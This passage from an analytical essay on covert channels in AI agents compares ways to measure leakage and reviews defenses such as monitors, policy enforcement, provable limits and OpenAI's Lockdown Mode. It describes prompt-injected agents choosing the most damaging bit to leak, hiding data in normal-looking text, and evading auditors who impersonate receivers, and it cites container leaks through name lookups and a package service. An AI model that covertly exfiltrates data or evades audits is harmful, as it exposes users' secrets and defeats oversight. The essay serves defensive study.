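The 1985 guideline would not recommend recording the use of a channel that slow, but the first message could contain the whole encryption key. Gligor noticed a similar problem with transient channels, which transfer a fixed amount of data and then disappear. Capacity calculations normally apply only to channels that can continue indefinitely. Gligor still advises analysts to consider a transient channel if it can leak a lot of data.

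| Unit | Where it works well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | Theft of large archives or model weights, and secrets that soon expire | A short secret sent in one burst |
| Bits per message | Yes-or-no answers, fixed lists and padded messages | Many small messages that add up |
| Bits per session | An agent that completes one task and then stops | Instructions in memory that continue the leak in later sessions |
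| Bits per secret | Keys, login codes and diagnoses | Facts that nobody listed as secret, and leaks through channels that nobody counted |

Schroeder de Witt raises a more basic objection, that limiting how much information leaks does not limit the harm. Suppose a service can leak one bit of a customer's financial records. An ordinary program has no particular reason to choose the most damaging bit. But a sender and receiver that can both reason may realise, without discussing it, that the important question is whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. The sender can then use the one bit to answer that question, which does much more damage even though the channel's capacity is unchanged.

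Schroeder de Witt argues that this is more than compression, which capacity calculations already allow for, because the choice of what to preserve matters. A limit in bits supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender does not choose strategically, the two parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a harmful fact, or the channel carries less information than that fact contains.

Prompt injection makes shared knowledge easy to arrange, because the planted text can tell the model what to look for. The limit on capacity can also be extremely strict. If one patient in a hundred has a certain disease, then the answer to whether a particular patient has it contains on average

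−0.01 log<sub>2</sub> 0.01 − 0.99 log<sub>2</sub> 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Even a channel that could send only one bit in its lifetime would have about twelve times the capacity it needs for this.

The contrast with older programs seems exaggerated, because a Trojan horse could also look for a key, and Gligor's limits already took the value of the data into account. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that researchers in quantitative information flow had measured leaks by how useful they were to an attacker, but notes that these researchers specify in advance what the attacker values, whereas strategic agents can work out for themselves which fact would do the most damage. The argument is conceptual, and some of the cited evidence that models can coordinate in this way is preliminary.

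Bits per second remains a sensible unit when the harm is spread over a lot of data, as in the theft of an archive. For a short secret, a limit on the total that can ever leak about it makes more sense. Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion is close to this, since it considers the length of the message and the time available. But to enforce a limit on the total, someone has to identify the secrets beforehand and add up the leaks across every channel, session and destination. That is feasible for encryption keys, but much less feasible for a diagnosis that first appears in the model's summary.

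When no practical limit is low enough, defenders can keep the fact out of the agent's context or make it less useful to a thief. Schroeder de Witt similarly recommends designing systems to limit the harm from leaks that nobody can prevent. Replacing keys frequently makes a stolen key less useful, but a diagnosis cannot be replaced.

### Setting thresholds and keeping records

Agents have no agreed threshold, and a universal one would probably be a mistake. Gligor argues that the right limit depends partly on who could receive the data. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be acceptable in a system that holds only Secret and Top Secret information, because nothing can leak below the Secret level. An organisation might likewise accept a wider channel between colleagues than between an employee's agent and the public. The administrator has to set the limit, but only the vendor can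 measure many of the channels.

The same division of knowledge applies to auditing. Gligor wants audit records to identify the sender, the receiver and the variable they used. A log of properties in the package service could have recorded all three. It might also have been unusually easy to interpret, since containers presumably had little reason to attach properties when installing software.

Only OpenAI could have kept that log. Eligible Enterprise and Edu administrators can review records of supported app activity, and Lockdown Mode by itself does not change which records are available. These records could help an administrator investigate an unexpected Slack message, but they would probably not show what a container did inside OpenAI's network.

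Auditors can do less about data hidden in language, because the sender can encrypt it and make the text look normal. Schroeder de Witt points out that auditors may not be able to test for a channel by impersonating the receiver. Agents that authenticate their messages could recognise the impostor and send nothing.

### The evidence behind each approach

| Approach | Proponents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
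| Measure capacity and monitor the agent's output | Metere | A benchmark of fifteen encoders, run on the product of Metere's own company |
| Distrust the model and enforce policy around it | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | A retrospective analysis of eleven attacks on real products |
| Prove limits on what an agent can see or send | *L3M*, *PerMIT* and *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* | Mathematical results that depend on the software matching its model |
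| Limit harm as well as information | Schroeder de Witt | A conceptual argument, supported by other researchers' experiments |
| Remove or narrow features that contact the outside | OpenAI | A public list of restrictions, without a published search for covert channels or estimates of their capacity |

The eleven attacks support the case for analysing the software around the model, because they were attacks on real products. But naming the principle that would have stopped a known attack is easier than building a system that stops new ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself describes turning a user's request into a correct policy as an open research problem.

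Metere doubts that labels can follow data through a model, because the model transforms the data. FIDES avoids this problem by labelling the model's output according to everything the model has read, but this also blocks some harmless actions. An organisation could use both, with labels to restrict who may receive a message and Metere's monitor to reduce how much information can be hidden in an approved message.

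OpenAI's approach has the least published analysis, but the argument about units supports it. Once a vendor removes a connection, it does not need to estimate the connection's capacity, and even the shortest secret cannot pass through. Schroeder de Witt concludes that, against a strategic sender, defenders have to remove a channel rather than just slow it down. But OpenAI can remove only the channels it knows about. Its containers already lacked direct internet access when Check Point found the leaks through name lookups and the package service. A company with the source code could, with modest effort, list every service that a container can reach and every value it can change there.
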